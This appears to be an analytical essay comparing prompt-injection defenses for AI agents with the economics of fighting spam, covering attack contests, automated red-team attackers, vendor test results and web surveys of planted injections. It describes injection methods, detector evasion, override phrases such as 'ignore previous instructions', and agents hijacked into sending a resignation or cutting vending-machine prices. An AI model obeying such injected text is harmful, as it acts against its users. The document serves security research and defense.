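As a group, people did even better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also tried, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed each text. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of one program. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed; with Prompt Sandwiching and GPT-5 Mini, only two or three in a thousand worked.

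Nasr and colleagues deliberately favored the attacker. They didn't try to limit computing power, and they gave the search each detector's confidence score, which a real product could hide. They also left out one form of containment, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text, because an injection cannot change such a plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) have since come to a similar view of the kinds of defense that Nasr and colleagues did test. They write in *PIArena* that many injection defenses first reported as effective later showed limited robustness.

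### A contest against an email assistant

An attacker who can see an agent's reasoning has an advantage that most real attackers lack. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest, run mainly by Microsoft researchers, that removed some of this advantage. Contestants wrote an email to a simulated company. A simulated user then asked an AI assistant to summarize recent emails or answer a question about a project, and the contestant won if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Contestants knew which defense they faced and learned which steps had succeeded, but they couldn't see the assistant's output or the exact name of its email tool.

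In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 621 people made 370,724 submissions. A second phase in March and April 2025 added 218 people and 90,916 submissions, for a total of 839 people and 461,640 submissions. The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open-weight model, or GPT-4o-mini.

Besides Spotlighting, the organizers tested three kinds of detectors. Microsoft's text classifier uses only the wording of an email. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the email to detect signs that its task has changed. The LLM judge is a language model instructed to flag injections. In the table, the share of successful teams is for the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, and the number of attempts is averaged over all first-phase levels. For the last two columns, the organizers reran the judge and the first-phase versions of the classifier and TaskTracker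 on all the emails that had triggered the email tool in each phase.

| Defense | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before first success | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% | 43% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 97% |
| All together | 17% | – | – | – |

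Fewer than 1 percent of the submissions in the first phase did everything the attacker wanted. Emails that evaded detection were less likely to control the assistant. Of the 180,000 that went undetected, 4 percent triggered the email tool, compared with 19 percent of the roughly 183,000 that a detector caught. An email phrased as a clear command works well on the model but is also easier for a detector to recognize.

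The text classifier did worst, probably because real work email is full of instructions. One winning email was written as a friendly note from a colleague who was in trouble with the boss, needed a confirmation sent right away and promised pizza and beer. A judge that checks whom an instruction addresses, and whether the user asked for it, has more information to use but takes much more compute. The organizers set the detectors to block fewer than 5 percent of harmless emails. If one item in 10,000 is hostile, as in the earlier example, a detector near that limit would raise about 500 false alarms for every injection it scanned.

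The second phase worked much like one turn of the spam loop. The organizers blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them, updated the classifier, moved TaskTracker to newer models, rewrote the judge's instructions and let people attack again. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all of the defenses were running together. Because everything changed at once, no one can tell which change helped most, but the text classifier probably wasn't it. The updated version caught 49 percent of the second-phase attacks that triggered the tool, while the original had caught 60 percent of those from the first phase. So the attackers had improved by more than the classifier had. TaskTracker did much better with a newer model, Phi-4, and caught 99.8 percent of the second-phase attacks. (Many of those emails targeted some other defense, so the figure isn't a purely adaptive test of TaskTracker.)

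The collected emails also exposed weaknesses that the older benchmarks had missed. In those benchmarks, less than 5 percent of attacks worked on Meta SecAlign, and in the ones that tested agents, at most 0.2 percent worked on GPT-5. When the organizers replayed attacks from the contest unchanged, 32 percent worked on Meta SecAlign and about 23 percent on GPT-5.

### Training agents on attacks that a machine finds

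Contests are slow and expensive, so developers now train language models to find injections, collect the ones that work and retrain the agent on them. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) built such an attacker in *PISmith* to test existing defenses, which they feared were creating a false sense of security. An attacker that hijacks the agent on more tasks seems likely to supply better training data.

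He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *PIPETTE*. They ran PISmith and an older attacker, RL-Hammer, against the same 560 practice tasks. On the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282. They then trained agents on each collection and tested them against three attacks that neither collection included. Two of these attacks revised their text over about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. In imitation training, the agent learns to copy what it did when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

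| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on the smaller. But only the first gap is large, and the others are one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) also points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the 40 tasks were a hard selection, because simple attacks had already broken all of them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that extra attacks do harm, but better evidence that they may not help, since training on two thirds more attacks did not reliably improve Qwen3-4B.

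He and colleagues suspected that the attackers kept finding the same few tricks. For example, an attacker that learns to tell the agent the user's task is already finished can keep collecting rewards by rewording that claim. Both attackers had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

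To check whether the attackers keep discovering new strategies, the researchers had a language model describe the trick behind each attack and used an algorithm to reduce the descriptions to a small set of strategies. Another model then judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks from an unrelated collection. If an attacker keeps discovering new strategies, its score should rise as it produces more attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early on. *AutoPI* (2026), which reports on another automated attacker, similarly criticizes most earlier tools for optimizing success rates without making variety an explicit goal.

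PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives its attacker an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy the collection doesn't yet cover. Its score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.60. Injections succeeded against agents trained with PIPETTE on at most four of the 40 tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks, 65 percent, up from 62. PIPETTE also trains the agent differently, teaching it to check each action against the user's request, so the variety of attacks may account for only part of these results.

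A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that quits whenever an email looks suspicious fails its user, so a defense's effect on ordinary tasks matters. Imitation training cut Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 40 percent to about 16 percent.

### Success rates in the developers' own tests

Those experiments used small or older models. For leading models, the main evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's safety tests. The table collects figures from three accounts of Anthropic's 2026 cards: *Prompt Injection Robustness* for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Digital Applied (2026) for the coding test in June, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for a general test by the security firm Gray Swan in July. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing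 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART benchmark | 100 | 4.8% |
| Most vulnerable Gemini model tested | ART benchmark | 100 | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
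| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage, because an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed at least once. If the coding figures are shares of all attempts, attackers broke a larger share of the scenarios at least once. The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but a sample this size is compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent.

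Newer models have not improved on every test. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents, and that it scored between the two on coding and computer use. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest agentic safety gains were in resisting injections. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, notes a further improvement against injections. But Anthropic also says in that card that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Those responses mostly concerned what the model will do for its own user, so progress against injections doesn't necessarily bring progress against jailbreaks.

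OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports large gains. It describes an attacking model trained against many defending models at once. The attacker was rewarded for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. In a copy of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red found working injections against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. A year earlier, when Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with their own search attack, the humans still did better.

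OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. In scenarios held out from training, the model fails on only 0.05 percent of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. It also resists more than 97 percent of indirect injections on several benchmarks covering browsing and developer tools, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability. But GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 Sol did. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to the finished defense, as a criminal would. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Sol might well do better than GPT-Red.

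### Running the spam loop on agents

OpenAI's browser agent, Atlas, is the best case for fighting injections the way mail providers fight spam. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that writes an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator returns how the agent would reason and act, and the attacker revises the injection and tries again. In one case, the attacker wrote an email that told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like these and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the findings to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and adds techniques it sees outside attackers using to this process.

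Spam filters get many of their labels from users, who see a spam message and can click a button to report it. Users of agents can supply few labels, because an injection may sit in a page that only the agent reads. The user then sees a normal-looking summary, or an odd action with no visible cause. Someone whose agent was tricked into resigning for them would soon hear about it, but might never find out which email was responsible. OpenAI gets around this by generating its own samples in a simulation, where the developer knows the hidden task and a program can check whether the agent carried it out. These labels are plentiful and accurate, but they describe attacks that a model invented, which may not be the ones criminals use. The PIPETTE experiments show how such a collection can grow without covering much that is new.

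A poisoned web page shows the same injection to every agent that visits, so a developer who finds it once can protect all the others. An email to one company's assistant gives defenders one sample at best, like a careful phishing message that misses every spam trap. In both cases, defenders adapt more slowly when few users report attacks. In the earlier example, one recipient in 200 reported the spam, and the filter adapted after about 20,000 messages. If only one affected user in 20,000 noticed and reported an injection, a defense that needed the same number of reports would adapt only after about two million injections.

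Attackers can also produce new versions of known attacks with little effort. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the contest's successful attacks into 12 families of techniques and write 500 new emails based on them. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2, without feedback or revision.

The clearest advantage that attackers of agents have over spammers is that they can rehearse more easily. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed more than 3,000 test messages to find its first good words. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defense. Contestants in LLMail-Inject, who had less information, needed between 89 and 506 on average, which one patient person could still manage. An attacker can often practice with an ordinary account on the same product, or on a downloaded copy of the model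 if it is open-weight, so the victim doesn't see the failed attempts.

OpenAI demonstrated this on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got a description of the system and practiced on a simulated copy. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. In its work on Atlas, OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers because its own attacker has more computing power and can read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. These advantages help only if OpenAI's attacker finds the same weaknesses as criminals before they do.

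A mail provider can respond to some campaigns within hours. Developers can update agents on their own servers just as quickly, because one update reaches every user, but producing the update may take longer. A developer can quickly add a blocklist entry or a line of instructions, but retraining a model also means checking that it still does its job. OpenAI calls its process a rapid response loop but doesn't say how long it takes to fix an attack after discovering it. In one of its examples, the improvement took several model releases. Attacks with forged reasoning, like the jailbreak described earlier, worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

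A chatbot developer can see the whole conversation, including the forbidden answer, so it can label a successful jailbreak without anyone reporting it. It also sees failed attempts, and a long series of them can reveal an attacker. It can update a classifier placed around the model without retraining the model. But a jailbreaker doesn't need to succeed in bulk. A single answer may be enough, and blocking the method the next day does not take that answer back. Developers lose these advantages with open-weight models, because attackers can test attacks in private and developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

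### Determined attackers and ordinary ones

One could argue that worst-case tests exaggerate the danger. Determined attackers also beat spam filters in the experiments described earlier, but the filters stayed useful because most spammers lacked that skill or patience. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited component that stops unsophisticated attacks. In LLMail-Inject, more than 99 percent of the emails that contestants sent to the assistant failed, even though the contestants were motivated and knew which defense they faced.

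This reply is right about attackers who only send a stock text. It is also stronger in 2026 than in 2025, since an attacker with 15 attempts now fails against the best models in about 98 percent of Gray Swan's tests. But many agents run on cheaper or older models, and the range of results on the ART benchmark, from 4.8 to 75.6 percent, suggests that their owners cannot count on the same protection.

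The low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when attackers can rehearse on a private copy. They can fail hundreds of times without the victim or the developer noticing, then send one email that has already worked on the copy. A spammer's failed message, by contrast, costs a little money and may help improve the filter. The skill involved is also becoming available to buy. Phishers can already buy TheMailer, and a similar kit for injections would need little more than the search loop that Nasr and colleagues used.

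How much adaptive attacks matter depends on what the agent can do. A filter that stops ordinary attackers may be good enough for an agent that only summarizes public web pages. But if an agent has access to a company's mailbox, the contents may be worth a few hundred attempts to an attacker, so results against adaptive attackers are a better guide to how safe the agent is.

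## Economic deterrence in spam and malware

An attacker who could get past a defense may still leave it alone if the attack doesn't pay. For a spammer who sells something,

profit = (*n* × *r* × *g*) − (*n* × *s*) − *F*

Here *n* is the number of messages sent, *r* is the conversion rate (the share of messages that lead to a sale), *g* is the spammer's margin on each sale, *s* is the cost of sending one message, and *F* is fixed costs such as software and websites. Filters lower *r*. Defenders can also try to raise *s* by charging for email, or make it hard for the spammer to collect *g*.

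Filtering can lead spammers to send more messages. As long as *r* × *g* is larger than *s*, every additional message adds to the profit, so a spammer whose conversion rate falls still does best by sending as much as possible. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that filters pushed spammers into sending more. To make spammers give up, defenders have to bring *r* × *g* below *s*, or leave too little profit from the messages to cover *F*.

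### What 350 million emails earned

Normally, only the seller knows how many people buy from spam. Kanich and colleagues found out by joining Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers. Storm's operators sent instructions through relays, which were also infected computers. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in outgoing spam to lead to their own copies of the advertised sites. Their copy of an online pharmacy let visitors fill a shopping cart but showed an error at checkout, so the researchers counted attempted purchases without taking anyone's money.

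They did the same with two campaigns that spread Storm itself by offering a program for viewing electronic postcards. They replaced the malware with a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard malware | April Fool malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
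| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchases attempted or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages, and filters then caught most of those. Of the pharmacy spam sent to the researchers' test accounts, about one message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. One in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy something, while one in 12 visitors to the postcard sites ran the free program offered there.

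The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, just under $98 each, or $7.86 for every million emails. The spammer would probably have kept about half, or $1,366, and the pharmacy the rest. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million emails at the time, so sending these would have cost about $27,800. The formula therefore gives a loss of about $26,400 before fixed costs. Even at $20 per million, sending would have cost about $7,000. With half the revenue, the spammer would have broken even only if sending cost less than $4 per million.

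Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators ran the campaign themselves and so didn't pay the market price. The pharmacy and malware emails went to nearly the same mix of mail providers, which suggests that one group was behind both. That group's main expense would have been *F*, which the researchers guess was the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers' relays handled about 1.5 percent of the botnet. Scaled up from that share, revenue from the whole pharmacy campaign might have been $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously, with about half going to the operators.

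These amounts are rough. With only 28 orders, chance alone could have changed the total by a third, and some of the buyers' cards might have failed. But the campaign would have lost money at market prices even if it had sold five times as much. Kanich and colleagues strongly warn against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

The malware campaigns made money only indirectly, by adding new computers to send spam from, perhaps 3,500 to 8,500 a day across the whole botnet. These computers kept the cost of sending spam low, and the income from spam made infecting them worthwhile. A defense that cut the pharmacy's sales would therefore also have reduced the incentive to infect computers.

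Spammers earn little compared with the damage they do. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio is probably higher, because the estimate compares American losses with worldwide income. If spam earns this little, even a modest new expense might end much of it. However, Rao and Reiley caution that proposals to raise spammers' costs may underestimate how well spammers adapt.

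### Postage paid in computing time

The most obvious way to make spam more expensive is to charge postage. At a thousandth of a cent per email, postage would have exceeded the pharmacy campaign's entire revenue, while an honest person who sends 100 emails a day would pay a tenth of a cent a day. But hardly anyone wanted to collect money for email. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to use computing time instead. Engineers now call this approach proof of work.

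In Adam Back's hashcash, the best-known proof-of-work scheme for email, the sender's computer takes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and puts it through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The email is valid only if the result begins with a certain number of binary zeros. If it doesn't, the computer changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Each extra zero doubles the average number of tries, so the designers can make the puzzle as hard as they like. The recipient's computer needs only one calculation to check the answer. Because the text includes the recipient's address, a spammer has to solve a new puzzle for every recipient.

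In 2004, Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle would have to be.

The first assumes that spammers buy their own computers. Each one costs about $1 a day for hardware, electricity and an internet connection, and the spammer wants to make $1 a day in profit from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that sellers of high-margin products could afford that price again. A computer would then earn its $2 by sending 2,000 emails. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds to keep a computer from sending more than that.

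The second calculation assumes that spammers use a million hijacked computers. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day in 2004. To hold spam to 1 percent of that number, each hijacked computer must send no more than 250 emails a day, so each email must require a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

The average computer sent only about 60 emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton had exempted, but email use varies a lot. They compared their limits with a day of records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, and allowed for spammers who buy faster computers than other people own. The last two columns show the share of customers who could not have sent all their mail within those limits.

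| Spammer's computers | Puzzle time | Limit per computer per day | Affected, by daily count | Affected, by hourly count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 43 seconds | 2,000 | 0.62% | 5% |
| Hijacked | 346 seconds | 250 | 1.56% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because many people turn on their computers, write several emails and expect to send them right away, while a spammer's computers can solve puzzles all night.

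The Storm measurements weaken the first calculation. At revenue of $7.86 per million emails, a computer that costs $1 a day would have to send about 127,000 emails a day to pay for itself. A puzzle that takes 0.7 seconds per email would prevent that, and hardly any honest sender would notice. But the second calculation doesn't depend on what spam earns. Storm's operators used other people's computers and electricity, so a puzzle would have slowed them down without adding to their expenses.

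Requiring a computational puzzle for each email would have helped somewhat by slowing down hijacked computers. Laurie and Clayton calculated that a million of these computers would each have to send 47,000 emails a day to maintain the spam volume of 2004. A 43-second puzzle would limit each computer to about 2,000, reducing spam to about 8 percent of legitimate mail. But the best commercial filters of the time already reduced it to about 6 percent without making anyone wait. Exempting trusted senders from the puzzle would spare more legitimate senders the delay, but Laurie and Clayton expected such mixed systems to be complicated and fragile.

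Postage on each message would work if attackers needed to send thousands of times as many messages as the heaviest honest users. For email, the difference in volume was far too small, so any postage high enough to stop spammers also stopped some honest users.

### The banks behind the spam

Defenders would do better to raise the cost of something that sellers of counterfeit goods need and ordinary senders of email don't. By 2010 most spammers worked for affiliate programs, which supplied the online store, took the payments and arranged delivery. The spammer brought in customers for a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale. Many spammers therefore depended on the same few suppliers.

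In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a chokepoint in this business, a resource that many attackers need and few suppliers provide. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and sorted those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software by affiliate program. They also placed more than 100 orders. For 76 of these, their card issuer could tell them which bank had collected the money for the seller.

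A chokepoint is of little use to defenders if attackers can quickly find a substitute. So the researchers also considered the switching cost, which is the money and time an attacker loses replacing a blocked resource.

| Resource | Largest suppliers | Switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar sold almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted over 10% of the web servers | From $30 a month |
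| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Setup fees and days or weeks of delay |

The 95 percent is a share of spam, not sales, because Levchenko and colleagues weighted each program by the share of spam that advertised it. They also assumed that all of a program's sites used the same bank, and their purchases confirmed this with two small exceptions.

Domain names also came from few sellers, but a spammer who lost a domain could register another within minutes. Banks were much harder to replace. Card networks treat online pharmacies and similar businesses as high-risk because customers often dispute the charges, and few banks knowingly accept such clients. The researchers couldn't find a middleman who would open a working account in less than five days. They kept ordering from the major programs for another four months. Many programs changed banks during that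 time, but the researchers saw only one new bank.

"Click Trajectories" proposed that Western banks refuse card payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could identify a seller's new bank with a single test purchase, faster than the seller could find another. This reverses the usual situation in spam filtering, where the attacker can change a message faster than the defender can learn to recognize it.

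### What happened when brand owners complained

Companies soon tried a narrower version of this idea. A brand owner bought its own product from a suspicious site and complained to the card network. The network traced the payment to the seller's bank and told the bank to act on the account. Banks that didn't cooperate could be fined and ultimately lose the right to handle card payments. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, raised its fines and classed online pharmacies as high-risk.

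For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) attempted 676 purchases from 25 pharmacy programs and 15 counterfeit-software programs over about two years, and 429 went through. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account named in the complaint, which the seller used to receive card payments, disappeared within 30 days.

Closing a seller's account matters little if the seller already has another. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked at accounts that had gone out of use and checked what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same program. The table groups the accounts by whether anyone had complained about them.

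| Accounts that went out of use | Number | Next purchase used the same bank | Next purchase used a different bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without complaints | 185 | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| All, with complaints | 48 | 10% | 69% | 21% |
| Pharmacy, without complaints | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy, with complaints | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, without complaints | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
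| Software, with complaints | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Most clearly, complaints forced programs to change banks. Sellers who lost an account for other reasons could often open another at the same bank, but after a complaint they rarely could. Moving was expensive because banks that accept high-risk clients commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes, and a seller who leaves under suspicion may lose all the money held. McCoy and colleagues say this loss could exceed $1 million in many cases. The seller also loses orders while looking for a new bank.

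The table gives much weaker evidence that complaints put sellers out of business. The share of accounts with no further successful purchase rose only from 18 to 21 percent across all accounts, and it fell among pharmacies. For software it rose from 18 to 38 percent, but the higher figure represents only six of 16 accounts. If complaints made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The table also counts accounts rather than programs, so a program that lost several accounts appears several times.

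Some of the purchases may have failed because sellers had begun to recognize and reject the researchers' test orders, not because of payment problems. The complaints against software sellers also began at about the same time as an unrelated banking crisis affected a Latvian bank that several of them used.

The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence that the complaints were more than a minor nuisance. In late November 2011, the operators of OEMPay, a program that sold counterfeit software ("OEM" in the trade), told their spammers that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing until they found another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", and a week later that all of the programs had closed. The second claim was an exaggeration, since at least two kept selling.

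McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one large manufacturer pursued every program and every new account it opened. A bank that took on one of these programs could expect another complaint within weeks. Pharmacies faced less thorough pressure, though one of their spammers complained in March 2012 that "Visa is burning us with napalm". Their business was also larger and more profitable, so they had more reason to pay for a new bank.

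McCoy and colleagues did not measure how much spam people received, so their study doesn't show how much the complaints reduced *n*. By some estimates, spam's share of email has halved since about 2007, but filters, botnets and the rest of the internet have also changed.

### How the sellers adapted

Sellers' attempts to hide from test buyers often drove away real customers. Fourteen of the pharmacy programs telephoned the researchers to confirm an order. Others asked for a driver's license or a prescription. After one program began requiring photo identification from new customers, a spammer who worked for it said that only about 10 percent of orders went through. Some programs accepted only existing customers, although in earlier research repeat orders had made up just 30 percent of sales.

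Only a brand's owner can complain that someone is counterfeiting it, so two programs selling counterfeit software removed the complaining company's products and kept selling other companies' products. Their banks continued to serve them. Pharmacies similarly began to offer sildenafil citrate in place of Viagra. This might protect them from a trademark complaint, but the drug is harder to sell to people who don't know the name.

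Others disguised what they were selling. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business. The share of pharmacy payments with a wrong code, such as the one for a grocery store, rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to about 70 percent in the last two months of the study. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. These arrangements were less stable than ordinary accounts because they broke the card networks' rules regardless of what the customer bought. Anyone could report them, and many banks closed the accounts as soon as they received a report.

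A few programs stopped taking cards and tried bank transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin, but this failed, at least in the software trade. People who want cheap software have little patience for unfamiliar payment methods and can easily buy from another site. So each alternative lowered the conversion rate, raised costs or limited what the seller could offer.

### Attackers who don't need a merchant account

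Pressure on card payments also affected fake antivirus programs, a type of malware that reports infections that don't exist and charges the victim's card for removing them. If too many victims dispute the charge, the bank examines the seller's account more closely. McCoy and colleagues cite research showing that sellers refunded some victims to keep disputes below that level, so they could continue cheating others.

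Ransomware gangs avoid the problem by demanding cryptocurrency, which victims can send without a card network or a merchant's bank. Bitcoin didn't work for the software sellers because their customers could buy elsewhere. A hospital whose files are locked has no other seller, and if it decides to pay, it will learn how to buy cryptocurrency. Chainalysis, which traces such payments, estimates that victims paid ransomware gangs more than $800 million in 2024, down from about $1.25 billion in 2023.

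In business email fraud, the attacker impersonates an executive or a supplier and persuades an employee to transfer money to an account the attacker controls. The victim's own bank sends the payment, which can go to an account at almost any other bank. That account only has to stay open until the attacker moves the money, while a pharmacy advertised by spam needs one that can accept payments for months. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but only if the victim notices the fraud soon enough.

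In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 21,442 complaints about this kind of fraud, with losses of about $2.77 billion. That is nearly 14 times Rao and Reiley's estimate of the annual revenue of all spam sellers worldwide, although their figure is from 2012 and excludes this type of crime. The FBI's total is also incomplete, since it includes only losses reported to the FBI.

The average reported loss was about $129,000. At the old price of $80 per million emails, a pharmacy spammer who kept $49 from a sale could afford about 600,000 emails for each buyer, while a criminal who takes $129,000 could afford 1.6 billion for each victim. Instead of sending that many, the criminal can spend a day studying one company and writing to its accountant. Even if only one attempt in a hundred worked, the criminal would profit as long as a day's work costs less than about $1,300. Charging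 postage of a tenth of a cent or closing a merchant account would make no difference to this attacker.

Defenders can still reduce what these crimes earn, but much of the reduction depends on precautions by potential victims. A company that telephones a supplier on a known number before accepting new bank details lowers the fraudster's conversion rate. A company that keeps backups out of an intruder's reach has less reason to pay a ransom. Chainalysis attributes part of the drop in ransomware payments in 2024 to victims who refused to pay, and part to police action against the gangs.

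## What attacks on AI agents cost and earn

Economic deterrence works best against attackers who want money and depend on a few suppliers to collect it. Most people who now plant instructions for AI agents on public web pages don't seem to be after money. Several teams that searched web archives for such instructions found mainly pranks, protests against data collection and attempts to influence search results.

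### What surveys of the web found

In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl for phrases typical of attacks on AI agents, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Common Crawl is a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google used its Gemini model to pick out phrases that were out of place on their pages, and people then checked the results.

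Many of the instructions were jokes, such as an invisible request that visiting agents change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include helpful context, and others wanted AI to recommend their business over its competitors. One site tried to waste agents' time by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but these mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The attempts that Google classed as malicious rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, though Google doesn't say how many there were.

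For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table sorts these injections by purpose, and some have more than one.

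| Purpose | Injections | Sites | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return a long list of random numbers |
| Protect text or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore previous instructions and do something else |
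| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal your instructions or secrets |

Only about one injection in 1,200 tried to steal data, and most of those asked only for the model's standing instructions. Another 157 tried to make the model run a harmful command, such as deleting a database. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted about 80 percent of the injections on their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues therefore interpret the injections mainly as part of a conflict between site owners and the companies that scrape their content.

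Most of these injections took little work to write. Just 54 templates account for 95 percent of them, and nearly all of the templates tell the model to drop its task and do something else. The researchers tested injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials, each of which involved summarizing a web page. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its formatting, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main text, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent.

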